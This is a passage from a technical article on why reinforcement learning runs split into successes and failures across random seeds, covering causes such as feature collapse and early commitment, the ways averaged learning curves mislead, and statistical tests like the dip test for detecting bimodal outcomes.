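The most effective single fix was to normalize the features entering the network's final layer by dividing them by their overall length. Large features alone then can't make the raw output very large. The table compares some of the changes that Bjorck and colleagues tested, with ten runs per task for each change.

| Change to the agent | Mean score, five tasks | Average standard deviation, five tasks | Standard deviation, walker |
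|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Normalize the actor's features | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Normalize the actor's and critic's features | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Penalize large raw outputs | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Limit the size of gradients (to 10) | 326 | 197 | 426 |
| Spectral normalization of one layer | 279 | 105 | 128 |

The penalty acts directly on the raw outputs, so its success is evidence that saturation caused the walker failures. Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, also reduced the spread, but it lowered the mean score by almost a third, and a smaller spread is useful only if it comes from improving the bad runs.

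Bjorck and colleagues then combined the penalty, an extra training objective for the image features, and normalization of both networks. Over 40 seeds, the standard deviation of the walker's scores fell to 6. Across 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half, although scores dropped on two tasks.

Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation had sparse rewards. For these, Bjorck and colleagues kept the extra objective throughout training and made the critic's targets less pessimistic by averaging two value estimates instead of taking the lower one. With these additions, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of the original. Saturation isn't specific to sparse rewards, though. The clearest example was the walker task, which they don't list as sparse.

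Normalization doesn't help every algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood applied it to PPO and SAC on 59 control tasks, with 100 runs for each combination, and measured the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores. The range narrowed for PPO, especially when they also normalized the earlier layers. For SAC, it mostly stayed the same or widened. SAC's scores varied less than PPO's to begin with, and Tanaka and Mahmood kept both algorithms' default settings, so SAC might benefit after retuning.

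### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A long search can also damage the network. Until the agent finds a reward, training pushes its value estimates toward zero in every situation. The network can reach zero by shrinking its internal features until they no longer distinguish one situation from another. When the agent then finds a reward, it is hard to train the network to assign a high value to one situation without changing the values of the others.

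Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the feature rank. They recorded the last hidden layer's outputs for n situations, put them in a matrix with one row per situation and divided the matrix by √n. The feature rank is the number of singular values of the resulting matrix above a small threshold, such as 0.01. It roughly counts the independent directions in which the features vary, and a rank near zero means the features have collapsed.

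The rank declined consistently only in games with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete a long series of moves to score. The decline was greatest in QR-DQN, a variant of DQN with many outputs, all of which had to predict zero. Lyle and colleagues also made the rewards in Pong sparser by removing the penalty for losing a point. In one unlucky run, the features collapsed, and the agent learned the game only after they recovered.

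These comparisons used three seeds per game and algorithm, and the recovery in Pong is a single case. Lyle and colleagues also found that Atari agents with a low feature rank tended to score badly. This correlation doesn't prove that a collapse causes failure, because an agent that never finds a reward will have a low score and little signal from which to learn useful features.

They do prove that features collapse in a simplified model. It has infinitely many outputs with fixed random weights, continuous training and no reward. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities between situations, the features Φ change according to

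Φ(t) = e^(−t(I − γP)) Φ(0).

They shrink to zero, and the slowest component decays like e^(−(1−γ)t). Real networks have finitely many outputs and train in separate steps, so the proof doesn't cover them. Lyle and colleagues suggest that real networks face an additional danger because many of their units output zero for any negative input. A unit whose input stays negative no longer receives a gradient.

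A fix called InFeR (initial feature regularization) provides more direct evidence. It adds several outputs to the network, for instance ten, and trains them to keep reproducing scaled-up versions of their initial values, so the features can't all disappear. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions scored zero throughout training, but with InFeR it eventually did better than Rainbow, a stronger DQN variant with a more advanced exploration method. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also concludes from these experiments that failures under sparse rewards come partly from networks overfitting to predicting zero.

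InFeR might also have helped the agent find the reward. The agent usually took its preferred action, which depended on the network, so changing the features could have changed where it went. We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much of the problem was in finding the reward and how much was in learning from it. InFeR also slowed progress in some games, such as Asteroids, though less so with a wider network.

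#### Overfitting to early experience

Networks can also overfit to early experience more generally. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained SAC to make a four-legged robot run. In one experiment, they collected 100 steps of experience, updated the network 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then continued with normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

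A second experiment, by Nikishin and colleagues, tested whether the network or its data was at fault. They trained SAC with nine updates per step, which made it perform badly, and then gave its stored experience to a new network. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the failure was in the learning process, as it was in the DDPG deadlock, where a stuck network could not learn from good data.

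Nikishin and colleagues therefore recommend periodically resetting some or all of the network's weights while keeping the stored experience. On a set of robot control tasks with ten seeds each, resets raised SAC's mean score from 484 to 607 and that of DrQ, an image-based agent, from 535 to 677. Deleting the stored experience as well was very harmful. None of this work isolates the effect of zero rewards, so it supports the idea that early training can do lasting damage, but not that long periods without reward are the cause.

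### Committing too early to a poor action

Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, change the probabilities of actions directly. Many subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from each reward. GRPO, for example, uses a group average. An action then becomes more likely only if its reward is above the baseline. If the baseline is too low, almost every action the agent tries becomes more likely, including bad ones.

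*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) analyzes a choice between two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. It uses natural policy gradient, which here divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. With a baseline of −1, the worse action's reward minus the baseline is 0 − (−1) = 1, so choosing that action makes the agent more likely to choose it again.

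Suppose both actions start at 50% and the step size is 1. If the agent keeps choosing the worse action, the probability of the better one falls to 12%, then 4%, 1.5% and 0.6%. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse action at every step shows that about 41% of such runs would choose it forever, although the better one earns a reward every time.

Chung and colleagues prove that this probability is positive for any fixed negative baseline and any positive step size. They also ran 100 simulations at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The share of runs that got stuck rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Runs at the same step size had identical settings and starting probabilities, so luck in the early choices was enough to make some succeed and others get stuck.

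If the probabilities of trying the better action at each step add up to a finite number, some runs never try it again. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general test. They suppose that an agent chooses the same action at every step and examine how fast the probability of choosing any other action falls. The algorithm's "committal rate" for the repeated action is the largest α for which that probability falls at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps.

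An algorithm's committal rate for an action describes how fast it stops trying other actions when it keeps sampling that one. At a rate of α, the probability of choosing another action at step t shrinks like 1/t^α. If the rate for a worse action is above 1, the algorithm has a positive probability of never learning the best one, because the sum of 1/t^α over all steps is finite only when α is above 1. Plain policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1 and reaches the best policy with probability approaching 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate and can fail to reach it.

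Mei and colleagues prove that algorithms in a broad class can't both be certain to reach the best policy and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, unless they have outside information about which action is best. Plain policy gradient, which converges more slowly, will eventually leave a bad policy, but in experiments by Chung and colleagues it could still stay near one for a long time.

Running several seeds and keeping the best run reduces the risk of ending up with a stuck one. If each run has a 22% chance of getting stuck, three independent runs all get stuck only about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability that all of them fail.

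#### What this means for sparse rewards

The theory applies to sparse rewards only under certain conditions. Mei and colleagues assume that every action earns a positive, noise-free reward. If failed actions earn exactly 0 and the baseline is also 0, a failure doesn't change the policy. A baseline between 0 and 1 is even better, and in the two-action problem it guarantees that the agent learns the better action. The agent can commit to an action that earns 0 only if the baseline is below zero, which could happen if the value estimate is inaccurate.

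An agent can also commit to a smaller reward. Chung and colleagues trained agents to choose among three actions that earned 1, 0.7 and 0, using the baseline that minimized the variance of the updates. Some runs settled permanently on the action that earned 0.7. A different baseline with higher variance guaranteed that the agent would learn to choose the best action.

Another experiment used a grid of four rooms with three goals, worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal farthest away. When the minimum-variance baseline was lowered by 1, the agents settled on behavior that reached none of the goals in time, and the average return over 50 runs was 0. The algorithm had the exact value of every action under its current policy, so bad value estimates did not cause the failure. Raising the baseline by 1 gives the same variance as lowering it by 1, but higher baselines led to better returns.

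A good baseline can prevent the problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient can be guaranteed to reach the best policy if the baseline is the expected return of the current policy. PPO normally uses an estimate of this baseline.

Mei and colleagues argue that commitment explains why PPO is so sensitive to random seeds, because PPO builds on natural policy gradient. But they leave open how PPO's limits on the size of each update affect the result, so their explanation of PPO's failures is plausible but unproven.

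### Proofs and measurements

| Cause of failure | What researchers have proved | Where they have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor–critic deadlock | It can occur with idealized functions in a one-dimensional task | About 1% of 10,000 DDPG seeds on that task |
| Saturated actions | No proof | Failed DrQ-v2 runs on the walker task; fixes tested on 21 tasks |
| Collapse of features under zero reward | It occurs in a simplified model with infinitely many outputs | Atari games, often with three seeds |
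| Overfitting to early experience | No proof | SAC on a running robot; resets tested on Atari and robot control |
| Early commitment | It can occur with natural policy gradient in one-step choices | 5% to 22% of runs with two actions; also a four-room grid |

None of these experiments explains the failed throwing runs. PPO doesn't train its policy by following the slope of a critic, so the DDPG deadlock can't be responsible. The runs may have failed because of early commitment or, more simply, because one or two hits among tens of thousands of steps changed the policy too little to make the next hit likely. Both explanations fit the success of the restarts, which gave the agent more attempts from states where it was more likely to hit the goal.

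## What averaging does to curves that rise at different times

Suppose that run i scores zero until episode T_i, when it first finds the reward, and then improves along a curve g that is the same for every run. Its score at episode t is g(t − T_i), with g equal to zero before the first reward. The average over many runs is

M(t) = Σ P(T = s) · g(t − s),

where the sum covers every search time s up to t. The mean curve is a blend of copies of g that start at different times, and each copy counts in proportion to the share of runs that start then.

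In the simplest case, a run jumps from 0 to its final score h as soon as it finds the reward. The formula then becomes

M(t) = h · P(T ≤ t),

which is the final score times the share of runs that have found the reward by episode t. The slope of the mean curve depends only on how many runs find the reward at that moment. A smooth rise therefore shows that search times are spread out. It is no sign of gradual learning, because no run ever scores anything between 0 and h.

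If every run has the same chance p of finding the reward in each episode, and its return jumps from 0 to h when it first does, the mean return after t episodes is h(1 − (1 − p)^t). This mean curve climbs fastest at the start and then levels off, like the curve of a learner that picks up the easy parts first, even though each run makes all of its progress in a single episode.

The assumption of a common g is sometimes realistic. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that had to reach a target within 200 steps. They initially learned nothing for a random length of time, which did not affect how they learned afterwards. The assumption fails if a long search damages the network, as in the Atari games where features collapsed under zero reward. Runs that find the reward late may then learn more slowly or not at all.

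### Ten runs that each jump once

Consider ten runs that first find the reward at episodes 50, 160, 290, 430, 600, 800, 1,050, 1,390, 1,900 and 3,000. These are typical search times for p = 1/1,000. Each run scores 0 before its first reward and 1 from then on.

| Episode | Runs at 0 | Runs at 1 | Mean | Mean ± one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.20 to 0.40 |
| 200 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.20 to 0.60 |
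| 500 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.09 to 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.11 to 1.09 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.40 to 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.60 to 1.20 |

The mean takes 1,850 episodes to climb from 0.1 to 0.9, although each run makes that climb in a single episode. With ten runs, the mean curve still has visible steps. With a thousand, it would look smooth, so adding runs strengthens the false impression that learning is gradual.

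Real agents need some time to learn after the first reward, and the mean curve mixes that time with the spread of the searches. If g only ever rises, the width of the rise in the mean curve is

√(σ_T² + σ_g²),

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the search times and σ_g is the width of one run's rise, measured in the same way. The larger of the two dominates. In the successful runs on the 20-row Deep Sea grid, search times had a standard deviation of 154 episodes. If each run had then improved in a straight line over 100 episodes, σ_g would be about 29 and the total width about 157. Nobody could tell from the mean curve whether learning took one episode or a hundred.

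Smoothing within a run has a similar effect. If each point on a curve is the success rate over the last 100 episodes, as in the E-maze, a sudden jump turns into a ramp 100 episodes long. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers often average an animal's performance over a whole training session and so miss rapid improvements within it.

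### Why the curve can't be read backwards

A mean of 0.5 over ten runs can come from ten mediocre agents that each score 0.5, or from five perfect agents that score 1 and five useless ones that score 0.

Any mean curve M(t) that rises from 0 to h could come from runs that all follow it exactly, or from runs that each jump straight from 0 to h, if the share that has jumped by episode t is M(t)/h. In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) simulated one group of human learners who all improved gradually but at different speeds, and another who all learned in a single step but at different times. The two groups' average curves were almost identical.

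A mean can also combine several kinds of failure. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* separates three influences on a group's average curve: how many bees never respond, when the others first respond, and how consistently they respond afterwards. The average suggested that bees needed at least three training trials to reach their final level, but most of the bees that responded at all did so in the second trial, after a single lesson. In reinforcement learning, a final mean success rate of 0.4 could come from 40% of runs succeeding every time, 80% succeeding half the time, or all runs succeeding in 40% of episodes. Better exploration might help a lot in the first case, if the failed runs never found the reward, but it would do little for the unreliable agents in the third.

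Reporting the standard deviation with the mean helps in some cases. The standard deviation is 0 when all ten runs are at 0.5, and 0.5 when five are at 0 and five are at 1. But two very different kinds of learner can have the same mean and standard deviation at every point in training.

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes a learner that sees items drawn at random from a set of m equally common ones, memorizes the correct answer for each, and makes an error only when an item is new. After n items, its chance of an error on the next one is (1 − 1/m)^n. This is also the share of runs still searching after n episodes when the chance of finding the reward in each episode is p = 1/m. With m = 1,000, both the chance of an error and the share of runs still searching fall to one half after about 693 items or episodes.

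At any single step, the scores in both groups are all 0 or 1, in the same expected proportions, so telling the groups apart requires following each run over time. The memorizing learner improves gradually, one item at a time, and its answers switch between right and wrong as errors become rarer. The searching agent fails every time until it finds the reward, then succeeds every time.

#### Relationships between two mean curves

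Averaging can also make two quantities look more closely linked than they are. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises this concern about "entropy collapse" in language model training. Entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are, and on averaged plots accuracy appears to level off as entropy falls. These plots typically average about a dozen runs, which can make a weak or inconsistent trend look robust. The paper argues that a strong relationship should also appear in individual runs.

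Suppose that in each run accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at a random time, and entropy drops from 1 to 0 at an independent random time drawn from the same distribution. Over many runs, the two mean curves are mirror images. A reader would conclude that the two changes happen together, but knowing when entropy dropped in a particular run would not help predict when its accuracy jumped.

#### Using the most common score instead

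Plotting the most common score instead of the mean can make a gradual change look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models of increasing width and depth, trained with many random seeds, on tasks where some runs succeed and others fail. At a certain size, the most common accuracy jumped because successful runs began to outnumber failed ones. The mean rose more smoothly, and the share of runs above 20% accuracy grew steadily except for a break between depths two and three.

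The median can have the same problem. In the ten-run example above, it is 0 until episode 600, 0.5 until episode 800, and 1 from then on. This looks like a breakthrough around episode 700, but the runs had been succeeding one by one since episode 50.

### What the band does

When a share q of runs scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). (This formula divides by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as is common for small samples, gives a slightly larger value.) If 80% of runs score 1, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation is 0.8 ± 0.4, so the band extends to 1.2, above the maximum score of 1.

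This happens at almost every point on the curve. The top of the band is above 1 whenever more than half of the runs succeed, and the bottom is below 0 whenever fewer than half do. When exactly half succeed, the band fits, running from 0 to 1.

The band also always excludes the smaller group. At q = 0.8, it starts at 0.4, above the failed runs at 0. In the same way, a band of one standard deviation could miss the 30% of PPO runs that failed on Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum task. With 70% of runs at 1 and 30% at 0, the band would start at 0.24. Some plots cut the band off at the maximum score, which removes the impossible values but still excludes the failed runs.

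The band is widest when half of the runs have succeeded, and it narrows as the rest find the reward. In the ten-run example, this happens because the runs succeed at different times, and no agent's score ever fluctuates. A reader may also misread the changing width as a sign that agents behave erratically in the middle of training and then settle down.

#### A mean between two groups

The split can also be between better and worse returns, not only between success and total failure. Patterson and colleagues measured a mean return of about −425 on Mountain Car, but most agents scored near −450 and a small group scored near −250. The mean was therefore too high to describe most agents and much too low to describe the rest.

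If every agent were exactly at one of the two peaks, a mean of −425 would imply that one agent in eight was in the better group. The standard deviation would be about 66, so a band of one standard deviation on either side of the mean would run from −491 to −359. That band would include the main group without showing that the better one exists. An experiment with only ten runs would have no agents in the better group 26% of the time.

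### How psychologists met the problem

Psychologists ran into the same problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the 1930s, Krechevsky argued that valid information about behaviour can come only from studying individuals, as Moore and Kuchibhotla recount.

In 1956, Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when researchers average them. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* explains that a curve keeps its shape if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on time. For example, the average of many quadratic curves, a + bt + ct², is another quadratic with the average values of a, b and c. An exponential curve, a + be^(−ct), does not keep its shape because c is inside the exponential. The curve g(t − T) usually does not either, because T is inside g.

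Estes also warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, as Smith and Ell (2015) note in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*. He did not reject averages altogether. A researcher who has a particular individual curve in mind can use his rule to check whether averaging would distort it. The rule is less useful to someone who has only the average and wants to know what the individuals did.

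The textbook chapter illustrates the problem with 100 simulated learners. Each answers at chance, 50%, until a moment of insight, after which its accuracy rises in a straight line. The slopes are similar, but the times at which the rises begin have a standard deviation of 20 trials. The average rises smoothly from the first trial, along a curve that none of the learners follows. The simulation imitates an experiment Hayes published in 1953, in which rats learned to distinguish levels of brightness, and its results look almost identical to his.

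#### Sudden learning in animals and people

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) found that group learning curves from several animal tasks rose gradually, while individual animals' performance often changed abruptly. People can also learn suddenly. When Smith and Ell lined up people's results at the moment each person learned a rule for sorting images, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

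Musfeld and Oberauer looked for sudden learning in a memory task where psychologists had long considered learning gradual. About 300 people saw many sequences of nine consonants, and about 300 saw many arrays of six coloured squares. They had to recall each one immediately and were not told that one of them was repeated. In both versions, average recall of the repeated item improved steadily.

Musfeld and Oberauer then fitted a model that estimated when each person started to learn and how fast, and separated out the people who never improved. The estimated curves started later than the average curve and rose more steeply. The two versions of the task differed mainly in how many people learned and when they started, and people learned at similar speeds once they had started. Likewise, one reinforcement learning algorithm's mean curve could rise faster than another's only because more of its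 agents find the reward or because they find it sooner.

Individual learning isn't always abrupt, though. Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. Their responses often began after a delay but then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning builds up continuously and becomes visible only above a threshold fitted the data as well as the more flexible curve that Gallistel and colleagues had suggested. A delayed start in an individual's curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing was changing before it. Likewise, a neural network agent whose score is still zero may already be gaining or losing features that would help it later.

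#### Power laws from averages

Averaging can even lead researchers to the wrong mathematical law. For years, many psychologists believed that performance improves with practice according to a power law. According to the textbook chapter, Heathcote and colleagues examined individual data in 2000, concluded that an exponential curve fitted better, and blamed the earlier result on averaging. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* describes the choice between the two laws as unresolved.

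This explanation uses the same mathematics as the gamma model of search times, where exponential declines that differ between runs average to a power law. With step-shaped runs, the mean curve in that model is h(1 − (1 + t/b)^−a). A researcher who fitted a power law to this curve would get an excellent fit and could easily mistake it for a law of how the agents learn.

### When the mean is the right number

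The mean is the correct summary for someone who wants to know the expected score of a run. If an algorithm scores 1 in 80% of runs and 0 in the others, a person who can train only one agent and must use it has an expected score of 0.8. No single agent will score 0.8, but the figure is right for planning across many such projects, or for a fleet of separately trained robots if only their total output matters.

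The mean curve also gives the right total when rewards collected during training are valuable in themselves. Over the first 2,000 episodes, the ten runs in the table collect about 1,133 rewards each on average. The area under their mean curve is the same, because adding up scores and averaging over runs can be done in either order.

Patterson and colleagues consider the mean sensible when a highly random environment causes most of the differences between runs. They warn against relying on it when every agent has to behave acceptably, because a smooth mean can hide agents that behave badly or erratically.

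The mean is also a poor guide for someone who can train several agents and keep the best. Suppose that every run of one algorithm scores 0.2, while 20% of another algorithm's runs score 1 and the rest score 0. Both algorithms have a mean of 0.2. After ten runs of each, the best agent from the first scores 0.2, while the best from the second has an 89% chance of scoring 1.

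## How often outcomes split, and how to detect it

To survey how runs differ, Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC on 59 control tasks, 100 times per task with each algorithm. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps, and each SAC run lasted 1 million. This produced 118 sets of 100 scores, where each score is an average over a whole run.

Each distribution looked like a rough bell curve, a single lopsided peak, or two peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood also applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely the sorted scores match those expected from a bell curve. At the 5% significance level, only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a bell curve. The other 68% is a rough upper limit on the share of splits, and the true share could be much lower, because distributions with a single lopsided peak also fail the test.

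The pendulum task, where 30% of PPO runs failed, is one of the two-peaked cases. Scores can range from 0 to 1,000, and the failed runs averaged close to 0 over 10 million steps. An agent that can't swing the pendulum up therefore gets almost no reward for trying, much as it would under a sparse reward.

Averaging each run's score over all of training can blur a split. Suppose that runs score 0 until they find the reward and 1 afterwards, that each has the same constant chance of finding it, and that 30% never do. About a quarter of runs would then find it in the second half of training. Their final scores would be 1, but their averages would fall between 0 and 0.5, in the gap between the two groups. The survey may therefore miss some splits in final performance. When Tanaka and Mahmood counted only the last 100,000 steps, the standard deviation between runs, averaged over tasks, rose from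 11.2% to 13.3% of the score range for PPO and from 6.6% to 8.5% for SAC. Ordinary noise in a shorter window could also explain part of that rise.

On many tasks, nearly all runs failed. The survey includes 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots and mechanisms. On 26 of them, fewer than 5% of PPO runs averaged 200 points or more out of 1,000. The same was true on 24 tasks for SAC and on 17 for TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Runs that all fail have similar scores, so a small spread indicates reliability only if the scores are also good. In Deep Sea, too, runs gave mixed results only on grids of intermediate depth.

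Stronger algorithms can still fail occasionally. TD-MPC2, a successor to TD-MPC, had the highest mean score of the four algorithms that Tanaka and Mahmood compared on these 48 tasks. Yet its 5th-percentile run on a sparse-reward pole-balancing task showed signs of failure.

### Larger samples from single tasks

In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times on Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. About 70% of the runs had returns near 20, no better than an agent acting at random, and about 30% had returns near 250. With these figures, the mean return would be about 89.

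Cartpole has a dense reward. The agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, so even a random agent collects some reward. Outcomes can therefore split even when the agent doesn't have to search long for a first reward.

The settings can determine how many runs land in each group. On Puddle World, Patterson and colleagues varied DQN's step size, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. The scores always formed two groups, near −600 and −200. Smaller steps improved the mean only by putting more runs in the better group, whose scores did not rise. Their other experiment on this task, in which only about 5% of runs were very bad, probably used different settings.

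On Cartpole, the best step size depended on the criterion. A step size of 2^−10 gave the best top runs, 2^−9 the highest mean, and 2^−7 the fewest catastrophic failures.

Runs in one group may vary more than runs in the other. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) simulated a gene therapy on a 5 × 5 grid. At each step, the agent receives a larger reward when the patient's symptoms are milder. Symptoms tend to worsen until the agent visits gene sites G1, G2, G1 and G4 in that order, after which they tend to improve for the rest of the episode. Although the agent receives rewards throughout, it is unlikely to complete the sequence by chance.

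Corazza and colleagues trained 50 seeds of Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each situation. The agent had no record of the sites it had visited. A dense cluster of seeds ended with low returns, and the rest spread over a broad range of higher ones. Sixteen seeds completed the sequence in at most 15% of their test episodes, while half of the 50 completed it in most of theirs. When they let the agent see how far through the sequence it was, all 50 seeds completed it in most episodes. The lack of memory was therefore a major reason for the split, although luck determined which seeds without memory did well.

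### Runs that end close together

Results varied less when Tanaka and Mahmood repeatedly trained networks with ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. None of those runs collapsed, and the middle 90% of scores spanned at most 5% of the score range.

Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without exploring, can be closer to this. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) compared four offline methods for reaching goals on four simulated robot tasks. For each method and task, they tried 64 combinations of values for two settings, with five seeds each. The variance of the success rate between seeds, averaged over the 64 combinations, ranged from about 0.001 to 0.006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

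Frequent splits would have produced a much larger variance than the one measured. If 30% of runs had a success rate of 0 and the rest 0.8, the variance would be about 0.13. Even if such splits caused all of the measured variance, they would have occurred in fewer than 5% of the combinations.

However, the experiment's design reduced the spread between seeds. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases. At the start of each phase after the first, every seed restarted from the same saved network, taken from the combination with the best results so far. These restarts would have erased any early failure. In the last phase, the seeds differed only in their minibatches and in the goals paired with the recorded movements. Some methods also scored low everywhere, which limits how much seeds can differ. On one task, the best combination for a method called CRL succeeded only 19% of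 the time.

#### Language models

There is less evidence on language models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs for coding competitions. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test up to a certain input size and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with six size limits in each of three set-ups, 18 runs in total. Late in training, the share of hard problems solved was nearly the same whatever the limit.

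If each run had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 18 runs would be only about 0.2%. But within each set-up, all the runs started from the same model, which had already learned to solve problems from examples. A failed run would therefore have stayed near its starting level, making it harder to notice than a run at zero. The 18 runs also had different rewards, so they are not repeats of one experiment. Zheng and colleagues repeated some training with other seeds to check that stricter tests still led to fewer slow programs and more wrong ones, but that doesn't tell us how much the solve rates varied.

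In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to carry out machine-learning projects. Before training, the agents already succeeded on 25% and 36% of familiar kinds of tasks, so they had rewards to learn from. After training, they succeeded on 52% and 69%. The ten attempts at each task all used the same trained model, so they don't show whether another training run could have turned out differently.

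#### Does usable data prevent a split?

Offline methods and language models may vary less across seeds because they have less searching to do. An offline agent starts with recorded behaviour, and a language model often earns some reward from the beginning. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) tests this idea on a small scale with an agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing.

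On a copy of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, the agent sometimes placed the right order and then kept going and placed another. It needed to learn to choose the action "done". Before training, it never did so in the recorded situations where it should have stopped. Sahu and Pandey trained it in two ways, with three seeds each:

- with reward alone, it chose "done" in 0% of new test situations in every seed;
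- by imitating the corrections of a stronger model, it chose "done" in 100% of them in every seed.

All runs trained on reward alone failed because there was nothing to reinforce, while all runs trained with corrections succeeded because they didn't need to search, so neither method produced a split.

Corrections did not prevent a split on a different task. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent had to click a small "Remote" filter button, which it wrongly treated as already on. Sahu and Pandey trained it with both rewards and corrections. Across five seeds, the trained agent clicked the right place in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test situations, compared with 5% before training.

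They attribute the failures to the very low probability that the agent initially gave to the correct click. But the agent gave "done" an even lower probability and still learned it reliably. Another of their suggestions, that a click requires precise coordinates whereas "done" is a single fixed action, fits both results better.

The quality of the data also matters. In a larger experiment on the Indeed task, Sahu and Pandey combined three separately collected batches of training data with eight seeds. The choice of batch explained 48% of the variance in scores, and the seed about 10%. Usable data can save an agent from searching, but the agent may still fail to learn from it, especially if the batch contains few useful examples.

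### Looking at the points

The simplest way to detect a split is to plot one point per run and look for a gap between groups that is wide compared with the spread inside each group. Repeating this at several times during training helps, because runs can move between groups.

Corazza and colleagues also trained 50 DQN agents that could see their last four observations. By the end of training, 68% of them were completing the gene sequence in most episodes. But during the last 20 of 501 tests, 39 of the 50 agents had their completion rate fall at least once from 90% or more to 20% or less. If training had stopped a little earlier, some of the successful runs would have looked like failures.

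### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a set of scores could plausibly come from a distribution with a single peak. For every score x, let F_n(x) be the share of the n runs that scored x or less. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between F_n and the single-peaked curve F that fits it best:

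D = min over F of max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|.

If the runs form two very tight groups, the dip statistic is half the smaller group's share of the runs, so it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.15 when 30% of runs fail. Variation within the groups makes it smaller.

To judge whether a dip is large, a researcher usually draws many random samples from a flat distribution, each the same size as the observed data, and computes the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the observed one. Using a flat distribution makes the test strict, because among single-peaked distributions it tends to produce the largest dips by chance.

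The dip test can miss a kind of split that is common under sparse rewards. Suppose 40% of runs score exactly 0 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cumulative curve jumps at 0 and then rises in a straight line, which counts as a single peak with a long flat tail, so the test would not detect a split even with thousands of runs. A plot would show the failed runs immediately. The gene-therapy results, with a dense low cluster and a broad range of higher scores, may be close to this pattern.

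### Comparing one group with two

Another approach is to fit the scores with one bell curve, then with a mixture of two, and compare the fits. Two curves always fit at least as well as one, so researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of runs and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. A lower BIC is better. A single bell curve has two parameters, its mean and its width. A mixture of two bell curves has five: two means, two widths and the share of runs in the first group. With ten runs, the three extra parameters add about 6.9 to the BIC, so the mixture has the lower BIC only if it reduces −2 ln L by more than that.

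This method also estimates where the groups are and how large each one is, but it has two weaknesses. First, a mixture can fit the scores better than a single bell curve even when they have just one lopsided peak. That may happen here, because most of the distributions in the survey by Tanaka and Mahmood failed the test for a bell curve. Second, several runs often score exactly 0, and the fitting program can place an extremely narrow bell curve on them, which makes the likelihood arbitrarily large. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum width.

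### A worked example

Sahu and Pandey applied both methods to the "Remote" button task, with ten runs. This task differs from classic sparse-reward training because the agent also learned from corrections. The agent's score is the share of recorded situations in which it clicked the right place, so the score doesn't directly measure completed tasks.

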